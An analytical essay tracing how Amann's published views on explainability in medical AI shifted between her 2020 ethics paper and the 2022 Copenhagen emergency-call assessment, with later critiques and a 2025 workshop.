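Between 2020 and 2023, Amann was first author of two articles on explainable medical AI. In the first, she and four colleagues argued that AI systems need to be explainable if doctors are to use them. In the second, she and a larger group studied a real system and concluded that whether a system needs to be explainable depends on the case.

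Amann wrote the 2020 paper with Alessandro Blasimme, Effy Vayena, Dietmar Frey and Vince Madai. The stroke project PRECISE4Q funded the work. According to the contribution statement, Amann and Madai developed the concept, and all five contributed to the analysis and the first draft. The statement doesn't show who wrote which part.

Amann and colleagues reviewed the literature from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, without collecting new data. They then assessed explainability using Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics.

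### The model that recognised the X-ray machine

Their best example shows how explainability can help developers. Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital built a model that picked out high-risk patients from X-rays. It performed very well there but badly everywhere else, because it had learned to recognise the particular machine that Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive care patients. A method that shows which parts of an image drive the predictions would have exposed this before anyone tested the model on patients.

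The example is also a good argument for testing, since the model's failure at other hospitals revealed the problem. An explanation would have revealed it sooner and shown the developers what to fix.

Amann and her co-authors accepted that there is often a trade-off between accuracy and understandability, with neural networks tending to be more accurate than models people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees. She blames the trade-off on poor modelling and wants developers to use understandable models from the start. Amann and her co-authors replied in 2020 that approximate explanations of black boxes probably have some value, and that developers prefer neural networks anyway. A good counterexample to the trade-off is a stroke prediction model that Rudin and her colleagues built. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports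 that it was as accurate as the best machine learning methods and as easy to read as the scores doctors already use.

In their 2020 paper, Amann and her co-authors examined the law on consent, the approval of medical devices, and liability. A patient who agrees to an MRI scan doesn't need every detail but must be told the basic principles and the risks. If an AI system is a black box, the doctor can at least explain what data goes in, what comes out and how the system learned from examples. American and European rules for medical devices had only vague transparency requirements, which Amann and her co-authors expected to become more precise.

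This has happened only in part. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of the role AI played in certain decisions about them. According to *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, the right doesn't cover how the system works and doesn't apply to medical devices.

### Two levels of explanation

From the medical perspective, Amann and colleagues compared AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know which chemical reactions a blood test relies on, but they can't explain why one patient's test gave a particular result. The researchers therefore distinguished two levels of explanation. The first explains how a system works in general, for example by ranking the inputs that most affect its predictions. The second explains a single prediction, such as why the system rated a particular patient as high-risk.

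They thought the first level might be enough for some uses, but that riskier ones would need the second. Even a well-tested system makes mistakes, especially with patients unlike those in its training data. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction can look at what it was based on and judge whether that makes clinical sense. Amann and her collaborators admitted that this catches systematic errors better than random ones.

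In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that explanations can help experts check a system as a whole but shouldn't be relied on for individual predictions. In their view, a doctor who sees an explanation of one prediction usually can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and has to fall back on intuition. They wanted developers to test systems thoroughly on many different groups of patients instead.

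Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, explained why the reasons given for an AI system's output may be wrong. To explain a black box, developers usually train a second, simpler model to imitate its outputs. The black box still makes the predictions, so the simpler model's reasons may not be the real ones. If the simpler model imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. Doctors may come away with "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the system works.

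Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to ask for clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Most AI devices in the United States had reached the market by a route that usually requires none. For a program that detects irregular heartbeats, they thought accuracy mattered more than understanding. One professional in Amann's stroke interviews already worked with such a program and couldn't check its results. But if a system helped decide which patients get scarce dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues wanted a model that people can understand from the start, even if it was somewhat less accurate, because the patients who miss out are owed a fair procedure.

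In their 2025 reply to the critics, Cinà and colleagues argued that the value of explaining a single patient's result depends on the kind of data. If a program highlights the kidney on a scan, the doctor can't know whether it recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. If it picks out a patient's weight and blood sugar from a health record, the doctor knows what these mean and can decide whether they are good reasons for the result. They also saw no need to choose between explanations and testing. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can reveal that a model is implausible before anyone pays for a trial.

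This is a good answer to the claim that explanations for single patients are useless, but a weaker defence of the 2020 paper's claim that explainability is necessary. Cinà and colleagues doubted that the methods were mature enough for guidelines to require them. Their point about data also applies within PRECISE4Q, whose partners planned to use both brain scans and insurance records.

### What should the patient change?

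The patient's perspective is the closest to Amann's earlier research. In 2020, she and her collaborators imagined a doctor and patient using an explainable system together to compare options. The system could show which risk factors matter most for that patient and simulate the effect of a treatment or a change in lifestyle. They hoped this would help patients understand their risks better and take a more active part in decisions.

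Alex Carriero, Anne de Hond and colleagues raised a serious objection to this idea in a 2025 paper. It is separate from the 2026 review mentioned earlier, though both titles begin *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They simulated a population in which they knew what caused kidney disease. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, and it predicted well when they tested it on another 100,000. Then they applied SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction.

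The model's most important input was a prescription for insulin, although insulin did not cause kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the prescription and the disease, but the model had no data on diabetes. A patient who stopped taking insulin to lower the predicted risk would probably get sicker. Smoking, a real cause, ranked last because it acted by raising blood pressure, which the model already had data on.

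Among hospital patients, old age appeared to protect against kidney disease. Older people had more of the disease in the population as a whole, but they also went to hospital for many other reasons, so a smaller share of the older patients had it. This result is a problem for the idea that doctors can catch errors by asking whether an explanation makes clinical sense. Many doctors would reject a model that treats old age as an advantage, even though this one was right about its patients.

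Carriero and colleagues designed their simulation to go wrong in these ways, so it can't show how often real explanations mislead. But patients who see a list of their risk factors will naturally ask which ones to change, and they can't learn that from an ordinary prediction model. Researchers can build models that estimate a treatment's effect, but this requires further assumptions, which usually hold for at most one treatment, not for everything on the list.

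### The four principles

Amann and her co-authors then turned to ethics. On autonomy, they argued that patients can't give proper consent if nobody can explain the system to them, and that a black box may not account for what they care about. For example, a system designed to maximise survival may be a poor fit for a patient who would rather suffer less.

Under beneficence, they argued that doctors can do their best for a patient only if they know when to rely on the system, and that they might otherwise follow it just to avoid blame. Under non-maleficence, they argued that proof that a black box works does not excuse leaving it unexplained when an explanation is possible, even though doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. Under justice, they argued that explanations can help people find and correct discrimination, and cited a medical system that had disadvantaged people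 of colour.

Some of these arguments are better than others. The patient who wants to suffer less needs to know what the system is designed to achieve, which its developers can state in one sentence even if the model is a black box. A hospital can look for discrimination by comparing the system's results for different groups. The argument from beneficence is harder to answer, because a doctor can't tell from a system's average accuracy whether it is wrong about a particular patient, but might be able to tell from an explanation, only if that explanation is accurate.

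Amann and her collaborators concluded that leaving out explainability "poses a threat to core ethical values in medicine" and may harm individual and public health. They allowed one exception, in the section on law, where they accepted good performance alone if no explanation is possible.

### Z-Inspection and the Copenhagen emergency line

For the second article, Amann worked with members of the Z-Inspection initiative, which Roberto Zicari of Seoul National University leads. An assessment starts with a team from fields such as medicine, law, ethics and computer science. The members describe situations in which people would use the AI system, then split into working groups and report the problems they find. They match each problem to the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI, combine the groups' results and make recommendations. The process has no fixed checklist, because the team decides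 which issues matter for each system.

This description follows *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, in which Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) assessed a tool that explains people's genetic risk of diabetes. In *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, members Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025) recommended the process as preparation for the AI Act, but acknowledged that there is little evidence on how such assessments affect a system's performance or public trust in the long run. Amann did not co-author either paper.

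The 2022 article has fourteen authors: Amann, Madai, Zicari, Dennis Vetter, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, Helle Collatz Christensen, Megan Coffee, Sara Gerke, Thomas Gilbert, Thilo Hagendorff, Sune Holm, Michelle Livne, Andy Spezzatti and Inga Strümke. Gerke, who works at a law school, had also co-written the warning about explanations with Babic. Blomberg and Christensen had initiated the system the group assessed, so they knew it well but were not neutral.

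The system analyses calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. The caller must then start chest compressions at once, because every minute of delay lowers the patient's chances. Dispatchers recognise about three-quarters of these cases. On past calls, the system detected more cases than dispatchers had, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them. The dispatchers who received alerts rarely acted on them properly, although they knew how well the system had performed.

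Amann and colleagues suspected a lack of trust, because the system gave many false alarms and did not explain its alerts. False alarms are hard to avoid because fewer than 1% of calls are about a cardiac arrest. If a system wrongly flagged only 2% of the other calls, most of its alerts would be false.

Amann and her collaborators imagined two futures for the system. Without explanations, it would need excellent results in trials that included callers with every Danish dialect and accent. But if dispatchers don't trust the system, they won't follow it in a trial, so the trial fails and they have even less reason to trust the system.

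In the other future, the screen would highlight the words that had triggered the alert, so the dispatcher could see whether the system had picked up something important or trivial. This would also be difficult, because the model belonged to a company and was not easily accessible, dispatchers would have very little time to read, and somebody would have to test the explanations as well as the alerts.

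Amann and her collaborators also took general arguments against explanations seriously. In one experiment they cited, people were worse at noticing a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Companies can also design explanations that make an unfair system look fair.

Amann and her collaborators concluded that the value of explanations depends on whether they are technically possible, how well they have stood up to testing, who the users are and how much time they have, and what part the system plays in the decision. They thought other researchers had neglected the system's part in the decision. Without an explanation, they argued, a dispatcher can only follow the alert or ignore it, so the system doesn't really support the decision. They conceded that patients might do better if the dispatchers had no say.

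They probably overstated the dispatcher's lack of choice. Under the Copenhagen rules, a dispatcher who gets an alert asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and the caller's answer is surely better evidence than a highlighted word.

Nobody had built the explanations, so the study can't show whether they would have helped. An experiment on doctors' prescriptions gives some reason to doubt it. AI advice strongly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence, according to *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*. Emergency dispatchers, who ignored most of the AI advice they received, may react differently.

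### Did the 2022 article change the position?

Amann's published position on explainability changed between 2020 and 2022, mainly on what the law should require. In 2020, she and her co-authors saw a strong legal need for explainability and called it an ethical prerequisite. In 2022, she and a different group warned against making it a legal requirement and against banning particular types of algorithm in advance. They considered the debate over explainability too theoretical and listed the 2020 paper among the works on one side of it.

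Amann and her collaborators still wanted explanations. If someone could provide accurate, well-tested and easily understood explanations for a black box, they wrote, there would be no valid argument against including them. The 2020 paper had already made an exception for cases where explanation is impossible, and by 2022 the question of what is possible had become central.

Only Amann and Madai worked on both papers, and they did not say that they had changed their minds. The new co-authors, including Gerke, may have contributed as much to the difference between the papers as the Copenhagen case did. Others in the network have since taken a similar approach. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Elisabeth Hildt, a co-author of the diabetes assessment, compared four kinds of clinical system, one of which gives no explanations.

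### The Hanover workshop

In 2022, Amann and her co-authors also called for an international workshop to agree on what "explainability" and related words mean. The 29 participants in the Hanover workshop of February 2025 discussed the broader question of how meta-research could make medical AI more trustworthy, but they still complained about vague terms.

Amann is credited with reviewing and editing the paper. A table of unnamed participants includes a woman whose position is "Lead Strategy and Innovation" and whose fields are trustworthy AI, ethics and policy. This is probably Amann, whose unit at Careum has that name. Participants gave these details before the workshop, so she had probably moved to Careum by then.

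In 2020, Amann and her colleagues treated transparency as another word for explainability. In the workshop paper, transparency means that developers and researchers disclose how they built and tested a system. Participants said it was hard to find out which AI tools were on the market, where hospitals used them and how well they worked. They found the AI Act's rules on disclosure too open to interpretation, and pointed out that companies fear disclosure would help their competitors.

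Bürger and colleagues propose that researchers register their plans before a study, follow common reporting guidelines and publish their systems' limitations and errors. Public registers would list approved tools, and the information would also be available in plain language.

Robustness means that a system works reliably in different places and for different patients. Participants identified confusion about the word as a problem, so Bürger and colleagues recommend distinguishing this meaning from the robustness of a study, which is the soundness of its methods. The two are connected because only a sound study can show that a tool is reliable. The authors know of only one definition that brings the two fields together, from a 2025 book chapter on medical imaging by Amann, Bürger, Livne, C. K. T. Bui and Madai.

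Their proposals on robustness include testing guidelines and checks by journal reviewers that a study's code runs. They also want studies of whether patients do better when doctors use a tool, since accurate predictions alone don't prove that. A grading system, perhaps with traffic-light colours, would show how good the evidence for each tool is.

All this is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that it would make AI safer for patients. The workshop's organisers wanted researchers' views, so no patients took part. Amann had called for patients to have a say in how medical AI develops, and they might have had useful views on what a plain-language register should contain.

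Explanations of single predictions play little part in these plans. Bürger and colleagues note that researchers can prove a drug works without fully knowing how, and that they can evaluate AI in a similar way. This is close to the argument that Amann and her co-authors resisted in 2020, although she was only one of 29 authors this time. The group also recognized that the comparison is limited, because a drug's chemistry stays the same for years, while a software update or a new group of patients can change how an AI tool performs. Hospitals would therefore have to keep checking the tool long after the trial.
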